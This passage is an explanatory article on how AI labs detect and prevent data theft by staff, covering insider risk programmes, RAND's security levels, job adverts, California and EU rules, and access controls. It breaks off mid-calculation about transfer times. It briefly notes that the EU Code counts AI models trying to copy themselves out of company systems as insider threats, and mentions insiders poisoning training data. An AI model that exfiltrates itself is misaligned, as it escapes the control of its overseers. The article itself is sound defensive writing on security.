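# Insider risk investigators at AI labs and how they detect data theft by staff

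## What an insider risk programme does

An insider risk programme is the people, rules and software an organisation uses to try to prevent, notice and deal with harm from those it trusts with access. In the United States, government agencies that use classified networks must run one, as must contractors with security clearances. AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, now employ investigators for the same kind of work, and much of their method comes from older cases in banking and government.

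An insider is a person with authorised access to an organisation's premises, systems or information, such as an employee. *Defining Insider Threats*, a reference page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), also includes contractors, vendors, repair staff with a badge, and people who used to have access. Insider risk is the chance that an insider causes harm, whether deliberately, through carelessness or under pressure from others. An insider threat is an insider who is causing harm or seems likely to.

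CISA and the researchers at CERT, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, use "insider threat" a little differently, to mean the potential for harm and not the person. CERT's main handbook, *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021), defines insider risk as the likelihood of such harm together with its impact. Earlier editions had "insider threats" in the title. The new wording reflects the fact that no organisation can afford to prevent every incident, so it has to choose which assets to guard most closely and how much loss to accept elsewhere.

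### Theft, sabotage, carelessness and coercion

People usually steal information by copying it, so the owner still has the file and sees nothing missing. In one of CERT's cases, a research chemist went through more than 15,000 PDF files and 20,000 abstracts in the four months before leaving for a competitor. They contained the employer's trade secrets (information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect). The company spotted the downloads only after the chemist had resigned, although their volume was 15 times that of the next heaviest user and they were unrelated to the chemist's own research.

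Sabotage damages or alters something instead of taking it, and at an AI lab the target could be a model itself. According to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026), the September 2026 revision of CISA's *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* warns that insiders with privileged access could poison training data or alter model parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* describes the new AI material more narrowly, as dealing with AI that people use to manipulate or deceive. The guide probably won't give detailed help to a lab worried about sabotage of its models.

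Careless exposure is more ordinary. CISA distinguishes negligence, where people know a rule and ignore it, from accidents, such as mistyping an email address and sending a sensitive document to a competitor. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) reports that CISA's own acting director uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT under a temporary exception to department rules. Carelessness can also come close to theft. Gardner and colleagues mention workers who took their own output to a new job without understanding that their old employer owned it, and learned that this was a crime when the police arrested them.

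Some insiders act for someone outside. CISA calls a case "collusive" when outsiders, often cybercriminals, recruit an insider to help with fraud, theft or espionage. A coerced insider helps under threat, while an employee whose password an attacker has stolen may have no idea that anything is happening. Rex Booth, chief information security officer at the security company SailPoint, told SecureWorld that when somebody uses legitimate credentials, malice is very hard to distinguish from a mistake or a hijacked account. SailPoint sells products for this problem, but his point holds regardless, because logs show what an account did and not why. Investigators have to establish the reason through an inquiry.

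### How the programmes arose

The research began before the regulation, in 2001, when CERT and the US Secret Service started studying computer crime by insiders in banking and finance. CERT published the first edition of its *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* in 2005. It listed 12 practices that would have prevented or exposed malicious activity in 150 cases from 1996 to 2002. By 2021, CERT had collected more than 3,000 cases and the guide listed 22 practices.

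That collection is the best evidence the field has, but it includes only publicly disclosed cases in which a court convicted the insider or found the insider liable. It therefore misses thefts that nobody detected and those that an employer settled quietly. Among the 1,515 victim organisations that CERT sorted by industry, finance and insurance made up 28%, public administration 20% and information technology 6.5%. Advice based on these cases may fit a bank better than a research lab where hundreds of people need to read the same code.

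The White House's *Safeguarding the U.S. Government's Classified Information and Networks* traces the push for formal programmes to the summer of 2010, when WikiLeaks published classified material. On 7 October 2011, President Barack Obama signed *Executive Order 13587*, which required every agency that operates or uses classified computer networks to appoint a senior official, run a programme to detect and prevent insider threats, and assess its own compliance each year. The order also set up a task force to write binding standards, and barred the new bodies from trying to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower law protects.

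A year later, Obama (2012), in *Memorandum on the National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards*, asked agencies to gather and analyse threat-related information centrally, monitor how employees use classified networks, train the workforce, and protect everyone's privacy and civil liberties. These requirements were broken down into 26 minimum standards. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) draws on assessments of more than 97 departments and agencies against these standards. A 2016 change to the industrial security manual extended similar duties to contractors with access to classified information.

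The order did not apply to companies outside that system, and Gardner and colleagues note that an organisation with no legal duty often struggles to justify the expense. Even so, by 2013 private programmes were common enough for an industry body, the Intelligence and National Security Alliance, to publish a study of them. CERT also moderates a group in which practitioners from industry share their experience. Technology companies started programmes out of commercial interest, and the AI labs' job adverts are a recent sign of this.

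### What the guidance asks for

CERT advises companies to start by listing their critical assets, meaning those whose loss or alteration would do severe damage, and recording who has access to each, how they got it and how the company can take it away. Asking department heads to name them does not work well, because each tends to name whatever their own department controls. Gardner and colleagues suggest that a group compare assets two at a time and add up the scores.

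They build fourteen components on top of the inventory. Several are predictable: a budget and a written mandate, monitoring tools, training, contract terms for suppliers, and a response plan with a deadline for every action. Others restrain the programme itself. Lawyers review its decisions at every stage, an oversight body checks whether it obeys its own rules, and confidential reporting channels let staff raise a suspicion without exposing legitimate whistleblowers to monitoring.

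The least familiar component is "positive incentives", which means making people less inclined to do harm by treating them well. CERT's researchers found that staff who feel more supported by their organisation tend to misbehave less. This correlation is suggestive but does not show that better treatment prevents theft, and Gardner and colleagues call for more research on employee engagement. They argue more convincingly that a programme can backfire if staff think it exists to catch them out, because they may hide what they do and stop making the reports about colleagues that the programme depends on.

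CISA covers much of the same ground but pays more attention to physical danger, and its guide includes workplace violence and visitor screening as well as data. The revised version recommends a governance group with members from physical security, human resources, IT, legal and privacy, and adds advice on remote work and dismissals. Covington's *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams* (2026) summarises a companion document from January 2026, which takes a team through four phases: plan, organise, execute and maintain. On its *Insider Threat* page, CISA advises teams to consider whether a person of concern has the interest, motive and ability to do harm. That test suits threats of violence but rules out fewer people at an AI lab, where nearly every researcher has the ability to copy something valuable.

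### Who does the work

Human resources knows who has resigned, who has received a warning and who has a grievance. Lawyers decide what the company may monitor and how it must keep evidence. IT staff run the systems and can close an account within minutes. Managers and data owners can say whether the person needed those files for the job, which settles many cases.

If these people do not talk to each other, they can miss chances to prevent an attack. In another of CERT's cases, three months after leaving a company, a support technician logged in with an administrator account that still worked. The technician changed the other administrators' passwords, shut down nearly all the servers and deleted files from the backup tapes. The security staff could have locked the account if human resources had told them about the departure.

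Each extra member of the programme may learn that a colleague is under suspicion, so Gardner and colleagues recommend that many departments supply data but only a small core team analyse it. They also report that programmes work best when they answer directly to the head of the organisation. Programmes run by human resources tended to become mostly about managing people, and those run by IT mostly about tools.

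The core team includes at least two jobs. A detection engineer writes and tunes the rules that pick suspicious events out of the whole workforce's logs. An investigator takes one suspicious event and works out what a particular person did and why. CISA's *Insider Threat Analysis*, an entry in the US government's catalogue of cybersecurity jobs, describes the investigator's job well. Its tasks include planning and conducting inquiries, preserving digital evidence and referring active cases to law enforcement. The entry also covers maintaining the monitoring tools, however, and a few of its tasks, such as "provide aim point recommendations for targets", come from military intelligence and make little sense in a company. Small teams may combine the two jobs, but separating them makes it harder for one person to turn the monitoring on a colleague for private reasons, a misuse that Gardner and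 colleagues warn about.

An incident responder finds outside hackers, removes their access and repairs the damage, and can usually discuss the problem openly with other staff. An insider investigator often deals with someone using access the company granted, and that suspect may sit near the person who supplies the logs. The suspect also has employment rights and a reputation. Gardner and colleagues observe that nobody can fully retract an allegation, because those who heard it will remember it even after an inquiry clears the person. The two jobs overlap when an employee's account behaves oddly and nobody yet knows whether the employee or a thief is using it.

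### The main tools

Data loss prevention (DLP) software inspects data that people copy or send. Depending on its settings, it logs a forbidden transfer, warns the user or blocks it.

A security information and event management (SIEM) system collects logs from many sources so that staff can search them together and rules can check them automatically. It can link records that mean little separately. For example, a login at an office desk is worth checking if badge records show that the account's owner never came into the building.

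User and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) software models the usual activity of each person or device and scores departures from it. It suits cases like that of CERT's chemist, who had 15 times the downloads of anyone else, but it may miss someone who takes a single valuable document.

### One upload, from log entry to outcome

In an invented case, an engineer at an AI lab copies a folder of 340 files from a company laptop to a personal cloud storage account at 21:42 on a Thursday. The data loss prevention (DLP) software on the laptop permits the transfer, because the lab lets staff use personal accounts for things like payslips. But it logs the account, the laptop, the time, the destination, the file names and that the upload succeeded.

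The entry reaches the SIEM system a few minutes later. A detection engineer has written a rule there to flag uploads to personal storage that include documents labelled "confidential". Eleven of the 340 files have that label, so the rule raises an alert. The UEBA software moves the alert up the queue because the engineer who uploaded the files rarely sends more than a few a day outside the company.

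On Friday morning an analyst begins triage, quickly sorting alerts by whether they need an inquiry. Nine of the eleven documents are slides for a public talk, which a cautious colleague had labelled confidential. The other two describe how the lab trains an unreleased model. The analyst finds no approval on file and no project that would explain the transfer, and passes the case to an investigator.

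The investigator agrees the scope of the inquiry with a lawyer and saves the relevant logs before their scheduled deletion. The investigator then conducts a lookback review, which is a search of the engineer's past activity. Gardner and colleagues advise going back at least 90 days for staff who resign, and the investigator uses the same period here. The investigator requests the whole team's logs to avoid revealing who is under suspicion. The investigator finds no earlier uploads and no browsing outside the engineer's own projects, and human resources knows of no resignation.

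Nobody speaks to the engineer until this point. The engineer says that the talk is next week and that dragging the whole folder across was quicker than picking out the slides. This fits the storage account's history, which shows that nobody else has opened the files. The engineer deletes them while the investigator watches. The lab records a case of careless exposure and gives the engineer a written warning, and the detection engineer changes the DLP settings to block labelled documents from personal storage.

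If the lookback had instead revealed a signed offer from a rival and a month of copying from projects the engineer did not work on, the lab would have cut off the engineer's access before talking to them. Its lawyers would have been deciding whether to sue, call the police or do both.

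## Why AI labs hire insider risk investigators

The two documents that worried the analyst in that invented case described a training method. A lab must also protect its model weights, hardware designs, business plans and customers' data, and each attracts a different kind of thief.

### What a lab has to lose

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and with suitable software and hardware they are enough to run it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains their appeal to thieves partly by cost. OpenAI reportedly spent $78 million on training GPT-4, and Google nearly $200 million on Gemini Ultra. Someone who stole the weights could produce about 750 words of output for less than half a cent, without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. The loss would also be permanent once copies circulated. RAND counted at least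 one leading model, and arguably two, that had already leaked irreversibly.

The weights of unreleased models are especially attractive to thieves. *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* (Acharya and Delaney, 2025) points out that labs use their most powerful systems internally for months before releasing them. A thief could therefore obtain a model more capable than any on the market.

Training methods include the model's architecture, the mix of data and the many small choices that make a training run succeed. A rival that learns them can skip months of failed experiments and build better models of its own, which it could not learn to do from stolen weights alone. RAND considers architecture harder to protect than weights, because many more people need to know it and an engineer can take it out of the building just by remembering it.

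Chip and cluster designs affect how cheaply a lab can train and run its models (a cluster is a large group of chips that work together as one computer). These designs would help a competitor that is building its own data centres, or a country that cannot freely buy advanced chips. US prosecutors accused the former Google engineer Linwei Ding of taking files on both chip and cluster designs.

Unannounced plans go out of date quickly but are easy to pass on. A competitor that knows when a lab's next model is coming and what it can do may launch its own sooner. Journalists and investors want the same facts. Plans can also leak by accident. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a mid-2026 essay, recounts how a misconfigured content management system at Anthropic revealed information about the company's unreleased model Mythos Preview in March of that year.

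Customers' prompts and files can contain source code, contracts or medical details, which a thief could use for blackmail or to spy on a particular company. A lab that lost this data would have to explain the loss to its customers and probably to regulators.

These assets also differ in how easily a lab can notice their theft. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, so a copy takes time to move, and the lab can limit how much data leaves the servers that hold them. A training method may fit on one page, so a researcher can memorize it despite any limit on transfers, and the logs may show only that they opened the document. Investigators can question people and reconstruct what they did, so they are most useful for the secrets that technical controls protect least well.

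### RAND's case for insider threat programmes

Much current thinking about security at AI labs goes back to the RAND report. Its researchers, led by Sella Nevo, interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff of leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They used the interviews and published cases to compile 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at model weights, in nine categories. Many involve hacking or physical intrusion, but the "human intelligence" category covers bribery, extortion, getting a spy hired, and pressuring the organisation itself.

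The researchers also sorted attackers into five classes by their resources, from hobbyists to the most capable states. Experts then estimated how feasible each attack was for each class, on a scale from 1 to 5. If an attack scored above 1 for a class, a system built to stop that class needed a defence against that attack. RAND used these scores and further advice from the experts to draw up five security levels.

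| Level | Attackers the system should usually stop | Main measures aimed at staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyists and untargeted attacks | Basic security training for new employees |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Regular training and logs of sensitive activity, but insiders are outside the threat model |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | An insider threat programme |
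| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | An advanced insider threat programme and occasional integrity tests |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised access for everyone who goes near the weights |

RAND grouped disgruntled employees with criminal syndicates because robust defence against either takes a similar investment, but the measures only partly overlap. A lab at level 2 may therefore be well defended against ordinary hackers and have no plan for its own staff, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level.

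The level 3 programme includes background checks on all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with access to weights or other sensitive systems. Staff also learn how to report suspicious behaviour. RAND supports this training by citing a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of taking data, which found that people had noticed something concerning before the arrest in almost 40% of cases. The figure covers only convicted employees, so it does not measure how often innocent colleagues cause the same concern.

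At level 4, RAND adds a stricter tier for people with direct access to weights, modeled on the US Personnel Reliability Program, which covers staff who work with nuclear weapons. This tier includes some monitoring of employees and, if possible, support from counterintelligence agencies. RAND acknowledges that nobody knows how well the integrity tests predict misconduct, though it says that some forms of them deter it.

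The experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk and deserved significant effort. However, only two of the 32 specialised in insider threats, and estimates for the human intelligence attacks varied widely. Some experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell as low as a few dozen, while others thought this unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. The most controversial measures at the upper levels were those likely to harm productivity, collaboration and workplace culture.

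RAND's summary listed insider threat programmes among eight urgent priorities for leading labs. RAND thought that most of the eight could be achieved within about a year, and that labs had not yet put them fully in place. Model weight security has since become a standard concern. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists it among the elements shared by the safety policies of 12 companies.

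### How secure the labs were in 2025 and 2026

Acharya and Delaney judged in 2025 that the industry's security was probably insufficient against sophisticated attackers such as states. The AI Lab Watch post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argued that a more modest target, security level 3, suited the models of the time, mainly because criminals might otherwise steal weights and publish them. Real assurance of safety would require level 5, but a company that adopted it alone would still face pressure from less careful rivals to hurry. Anthropic was then the only company that said it wanted to protect weights from states, and the post expressed doubt that Anthropic would manage this in time.

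*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading labs at roughly level 3 in 2026. This is one analyst's estimate, not an audit result, and some of the evidence in the essay points lower. In April 2026, on the day Anthropic began offering Mythos Preview to selected organisations, a group of unauthorised users reached the model through access that Anthropic had given to a contractor. A few weeks earlier, the company had accidentally exposed source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. The essay describes these lapses as signs of a low baseline.

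These incidents came mostly from carelessness, along with a supplier having too much access, and an insider risk programme is supposed to deal with both. As far as the essay reports, none was a deliberate theft by an employee. But even a lab that had truly reached level 3 would still be exposed to an employee whom a foreign intelligence service had recruited or threatened, because RAND does not expect a system to withstand most state operations until level 4. This helps explain why labs look for investigators with a background in counterintelligence, the work of finding and stopping foreign spies.

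### What the job adverts show

OpenAI's first advert for an insider risk investigator, in 2024, described something close to an intelligence analyst's job. The title was *Open Source Insider Risk Investigator*, where "open source" means publicly available information, not software. The investigator would search social media, news and public records for signs of insider risk and of foreign governments involved in stealing intellectual property. They would also research the backgrounds of people and organisations, write reports for senior managers, and work with law enforcement. OpenAI wanted someone who understood foreign intelligence services, but did not ask for experience with the kind of logs the company keeps.

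Two undated OpenAI adverts appear to have come next. In *Insider Risk Investigator*, the job still includes public research, but the investigator also analyses internal data, leads inquiries with lawyers and human resources, and designs DLP controls. Applicants need hands-on experience of SIEM systems and behaviour analytics. *Insider Risk Detection Engineer* lists the same duties, and its text still describes a "Technical Insider Risk Investigator", so OpenAI seems to have renamed the job before rewriting the description.

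By 2026 the job's duties had changed too. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* builds automated systems for detection and investigation, and measures and tunes the rules that raise alerts. The engineer has to write scripts and know cloud infrastructure, and works on all aspects of detection and response with "a strong emphasis" on insiders. The duties no longer include background research on individuals. But the engineer gives technical evidence to "peer investigative teams", so OpenAI probably still has investigators and has divided the work between them and the engineers.

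Anthropic moved in the other direction, from devices towards people. In 2025 it advertised for an *Insider Risk Investigator* to build up an in-house hardware forensics service, which recovers evidence from phones and computers. The investigator would write procedures for chain of custody, the record of who has handled each piece of evidence, so that the evidence would stand up in legal proceedings. The duties already included interviews, but most of the specialist requirements concerned forensic tools.

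Anthropic's *Insider Risk Investigator, Technical & Human Intelligence* (2026) does not mention those tools. The investigator interviews employees, analyses logs from SIEM, DLP and behaviour analytics systems, and assesses outside threats aimed at staff. Anthropic expects the investigator to speed up this work with its AI model, Claude. It asks for experience in either counterintelligence or using public information to assess threats, and would like applicants to know the methods of state-backed attackers.

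A later version of the 2026 advert, again called *Insider Risk Investigator*, lists triaging "custom technical detection alerts" as the first duty, which implies that someone else at Anthropic writes detection rules for the company's own systems. Anthropic also lowered the experience requirement and asked for at least a year or two in the private sector, probably because it expected many applicants from government. One of the job's three locations is Washington.

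| Advert | Date | Experience asked for | Annual salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, open source investigator | 2024 | 3+ years | Not given |
| OpenAI, insider risk investigator | Undated | 5+ years | Not given |
| OpenAI, detection engineer | Undated | 5+ years | Not given |
| OpenAI, insider threat security engineer | 2026 | 5+ years | $266,000–385,000 plus equity |
| Anthropic, forensics investigator | 2025 | 8+ years, including 5+ of interviewing | $220,000–275,000 |
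| Anthropic, technical and human intelligence | 2026 | 8+ years, including 5+ of interviewing | $245,000–305,000 |
| Anthropic, later version | 2026 | 5–8 years, including 3–5 of interviewing | $245,000–305,000 |

Anthropic's pay range rose by about 11% between 2025 and 2026. The top of OpenAI's pay range is $80,000 higher than the top of Anthropic's, perhaps because an engineer who can build detection systems could take many other jobs in the industry.

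Job adverts are decent evidence of which skills the labs think they lack, but they reveal little about investigators' daily work. They do not show whether the company hired anyone, how large the team is, or how many of its inquiries end with an innocent explanation. Anthropic's request for experience with phone forensics, for example, does not establish how often it examines phones, or whether it examines employees' own. Recruiters also copy text from one advert to the next, as OpenAI's renamed job shows, and they have good reason to leave out anything that would help a thief.

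### What California and the EU require

California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. According to the text in the AGORA database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), "large frontier developers" must publish a framework describing, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". These developers are companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and that, counting affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

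The word "internal" means that a company must write about insiders as well as hackers to satisfy the law, and "modification" extends the requirement from theft to sabotage. The law doesn't require any specific measure against insiders, but a company must follow the framework it publishes and must not make materially false statements about whether it has done so. A lab that promised more in its framework than it delivered could therefore break the law.

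Outsiders will find this hard to check because a company may remove details to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity, as long as it explains the type of redaction as far as it can and keeps the full text for five years. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a complete account of how a lab catches insiders would help them avoid detection. The reporting rules are also narrow. Theft of weights by itself counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury, so an employee could steal a model without the lab having a duty under this rule to tell the state. The provision on weights doesn't cover training methods or customer data.

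The EU is more specific about staff. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI, companies that sign the safety and security chapter agree to:

- check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control such access
- train people to recognise and report insider threats
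- test the integrity of personnel periodically
- have a security team monitor alerts and respond to breaches.

Several of these measures resemble RAND's, though RAND's scheme includes integrity tests only at level 4. The Code uses "insider threats" more broadly than most security teams do, to include accidental leaks and AI models that try to copy themselves out of a company's systems. Signatories have to isolate models and check training data for tampering, which is more a job for engineers than for investigators.

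The Code is voluntary, but it offers a way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

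The EU AI Act's obligations for the most advanced models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission says that its AI Office then spent a year discussing compliance with providers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, inspect models and impose fines. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), by the American law firm Wilson Sonsini, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with tens of billions in revenue, a 3% fine would cost far more than a team of investigators.

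### A dedicated team or general security staff

Neither text says a lab should employ an insider risk investigator. A lab could instead give the work to the security staff who already watch for hackers, and there are sensible arguments for doing so.

RAND's most important defences against insiders at level 3 are giving fewer people access to the weights and making the weights harder to copy through the software those people use. Security engineers build these defences, which also stop an outsider who has stolen an employee's login. If one team handles both insiders and outsiders, it doesn't have to hand over a case when nobody yet knows whether an employee or a hacker is behind an odd transfer. A small lab also may not have enough work for a specialist investigator. For level 3, RAND suggests a security team of two dozen people or 5% of headcount, whichever is larger, and two dozen is already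 a lot for a company of 200.

General security staff are not necessarily trained to question people. Anthropic asks for years of experience in investigative interviews for insider risk investigators, while OpenAI's advert for a security engineer does not mention interviewing. A clumsy interview can prompt a thief to delete evidence or an innocent researcher to leave. General security staff also tend to put off slow investigations, such as one into a pattern of small downloads over four months, when they have urgent work, such as responding to an attack on the company's servers.

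Another problem with asking security engineers to do everything is that they are insiders themselves, often with unusually wide access, so someone else has to be able to investigate them. A separate investigator helps only if that person can get the logs without asking the suspect's team and reports to someone outside that team.

For a lab with thousands of employees, I would expect these points to outweigh the cost of a few salaries.

 

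Detection engineering is easier to share than investigation, because the same logs and kinds of rule can help detect both hackers and insiders. OpenAI's 2026 job advert suggests roughly this split, with engineers covering both threats and separate teams investigating. No published comparison shows that labs with dedicated investigators lose less to theft, so the case for hiring them rests on reasoning and on experience in older industries.

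### Company secrets and public safety

A lab's interests only partly coincide with the public's, which raises the question of whether these teams mainly protect corporate secrets. Anthropic's 2025 advert is some evidence that they do, because it defines the team's purpose as reducing risks to the company's "IP and trade secrets". The 2026 versions refer instead to people, data and infrastructure, and in the later one Anthropic asks for someone who understands what is at stake in AI safety. The new wording may reflect a wider job or simply better drafting. None of the seven adverts mentions whistleblowers, although CERT advises insider risk programmes to protect them.

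If a model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, the theft of its weights would endanger the public. RAND treats this as a reason for security separate from the commercial one, but acknowledges a lively debate about which models need securing, if any.

The EU's rules suggest that the safety argument for preventing theft does not apply to every model. *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a summary of the Code, explains that the security duties do not cover a model less capable than one anyone can already download. Stealing such a model would add little danger, though its owner would still lose money. Training methods are harder to classify. They could help a reckless developer catch up, but ordinary competitors want them too. Keeping a launch date secret protects almost nobody except the company.

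Investigators use the same tools for all of these, so a log search that finds a spy can also find an employee who showed a journalist evidence of a skipped safety test. SB 53 protects some staff who report serious dangers, and the experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter asked for a dedicated channel for AI whistleblowers, with clear rules on disclosing trade secrets. Labs could answer part of the objection by publishing how many of their inquiries concerned weights or customer data and how many concerned conversations with the press.

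## Limiting who can reach and move sensitive data

Labs try to cut the number of people who can reach valuable data so that investigators have fewer people to check after a theft. An investigator can check everyone if twenty people could have copied a missing file, but may never find out who did if two thousand could have. Labs also try to slow down large transfers by people who still have access.

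The lab lists and ranks its assets, then checks who can read or copy each one. It removes access that people don't need and requires a second person's approval for the most dangerous actions.

### From a list of assets to a list of people

A lab can rank its assets using the paired comparisons that Gardner and colleagues suggest. The list has to include every copy of a model, because a thief needs only the least protected one. A model exists in many copies because a training run saves the weights at intervals, researchers adapt them for experiments, and every data centre that serves customers needs a set.

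The access settings on a copy of a model's weights may not list everyone who can reach it. Suppose a lab checks the storage folder for its newest model. The settings list 12 people and a group called "research infrastructure", which has 85 members, some of whom changed teams a year ago. They also let a nightly testing program read the folder, and 300 engineers can edit that program, which in effect gives them access too. Close to 400 people can therefore reach the weights, though the settings list only 12 by name.

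Code review limits that last route, because a colleague has to read a change before the program runs it. In non-binding plans from October 2024, Anthropic paired approval for access to weights with mandatory review of production code so that no employee would have standing, high-level access to the weights.

The lab should also separate people who need to use a model from people who need its files. RAND points out that most uses of weights do not require full read access. A researcher can send questions or experiments to an application programming interface (API), which is software that runs next to the weights and returns only the results. Customers use models in the same way.

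In an April 2026 incident, the separation protected the weights, but contractors still got far more access than their work required. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key, a kind of password for software, and used models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, so this appears to be the contractor incident described earlier. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of Anthropic's report on ai.rud.is, reports that the contractors could query the model for about two weeks but nobody reached the weights.

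### Least privilege and access that expires

Least privilege means giving each person only the access their current job needs. Most organisations assign access by role, so a new member of the evaluation team automatically gets what evaluators need. People who change roles tend to keep their old access, because their new manager asks for new access at once but nobody has a reason to ask for the old access to be removed.

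A lab can correct this by comparing who has access with who uses it. If only 20 of the 85 people in the invented group have opened the folder in three months, the lab can remove access for the other 65 and give them a quick way to ask for it back. If restoring access takes a week, managers will ask for more access than their staff need, just in case.

Limiting how long each person has access reduces the risk further. If twenty people have permanent access to the weights, there are 3,360 person-hours a week in which someone could copy them. If each person needs the weights for four hours a week and has access only during those hours, the total falls to 80. Access records also become more useful to investigators, because any access outside an approved period is unusual.

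Temporary access is different from frequent logins, though companies often list the two together. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says it makes staff with privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour. An outsider who has hijacked a session loses it within the hour, but an employee can log in again.

### Approval from a second person

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a system of this kind for model weights. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's name for the stronger safeguards it introduced with Claude Opus 4, mainly because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction. An employee who wants access to the weights proves their identity with a physical security key and writes a justification. Another person must authorise the request when it is made, and the access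 expires automatically.

The system was meant partly to stop hackers, who would have to take over two accounts instead of one, but it also requires an employee acting alone to persuade a colleague. If the employee gives a false reason, the lab has a record of it and the colleague can serve as a witness.

Two employees can conspire, but a more ordinary weakness is that people who approve requests all day stop reading them. Anthropic's February report gives some evidence of this from a related case, the commands that its coding tool asks staff to approve before it runs them. Anthropic judged these human checks weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because nearly all the commands are harmless and staff have stopped being careful. Requests for model weights are rarer and more serious, so staff may well check them more carefully, but the finding is still a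 reason to keep such requests rare.

For that reason, a lab should limit the requirement to a short list of actions, such as copying weights out of their usual environment. The list should also include changes to the controls, such as adding an approver, raising a transfer limit or switching off a log. Otherwise an administrator could remove the rule without anyone else's consent and then do what it forbade.

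### Secret projects

Staff have to read some secrets to work on them, so a lab can't hide those secrets behind an API. It can instead divide staff into compartments, so that only a project's members can see its documents, code and discussions.

OpenAI reportedly tightened access to its sensitive data during 2024 and 2025. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company had introduced "information tenting", under which staff working on a secret model checked that a colleague was also in the tent before discussing it in a shared office. OpenAI had also reportedly moved some of its technology onto computers without an internet connection, put fingerprint scanners on certain rooms, and blocked outside connections unless someone had approved them. The newspaper linked these measures to fears of foreign spying and to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which OpenAI suspected of training on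 its models' output. Restricting what staff can access would not prevent that kind of training, because the suspicion concerned the use of a public product.

Anthropic planned something similar in 2024, with several clearance levels and separate permissions for each role. The plans mentioned training techniques and hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before a training run. Limiting who can see such small secrets is the main technical way to protect them.

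Compartments also make it harder for staff to check what their employer is doing. Anthropic used to share the full text of its risk reports with all staff who held its regular clearance. The July revision of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reduced this group to at least 200 employees, citing the company's growth and the high sensitivity of some material. Other staff still get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic had previously described wide circulation as a safeguard, because employees who saw the full report could object if the public version was misleading. Sharing the full report with fewer people reduces the risk of a leak but also the chance that someone will object.

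### Managed devices and isolated environments

A managed device is a laptop or phone that the lab owns and controls. The lab can decide which programs run on it, install updates, and lock it remotely. Anthropic lets only approved managed devices log in to systems that contain weights, and those devices can run only approved software. An employee therefore can't connect a home computer to those systems or install an unapproved file-transfer program. Managed devices also keep work on the lab's own machines, so an investigator can examine it later without asking permission to search an employee's personal device, though local law may still limit the search.

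An isolated environment is a group of computers with few or no connections to the rest of the network. The strictest form is an air gap, with no network cable or wireless link to the outside. To use an isolated environment, staff must either work in a particular room or use a tightly restricted remote connection.

RAND notes that a lab selling access to its models can't put every copy of the weights behind an air gap, because customers expect the models to be available online at all times. The lab could isolate the copies that researchers use, but researchers constantly move code, data and results around, and isolation would prevent that.

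Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its safety targets, describes a small mock-up of its research systems under "extreme security practices". In May 2026 the company wrote that, after early discussions, it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, Anthropic (2026) had built prototype environments and run work in them to measure how much they reduced productivity, but it had not given physical security the same attention. It planned to move some inference systems, which run finished models, into isolated environments soon.

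Starting with inference makes sense because a system that serves customers does the same thing all day and needs only a narrow channel for text to go in and out. A strict limit on that channel is therefore practical.

### How long a transfer takes

An egress limit is a cap on how much data can leave a protected network, or how fast. Its value depends on simple arithmetic:

time = size / bandwidth

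Companies usually give file sizes in bytes and network speeds in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits. The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fill 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, transferring them takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 10 megabits per second, it takes a hundred times as long.

Now take 2,000 pages of research documents at 100 kilobytes a page. They come to 200 megabytes, or 1.6 billion bits.

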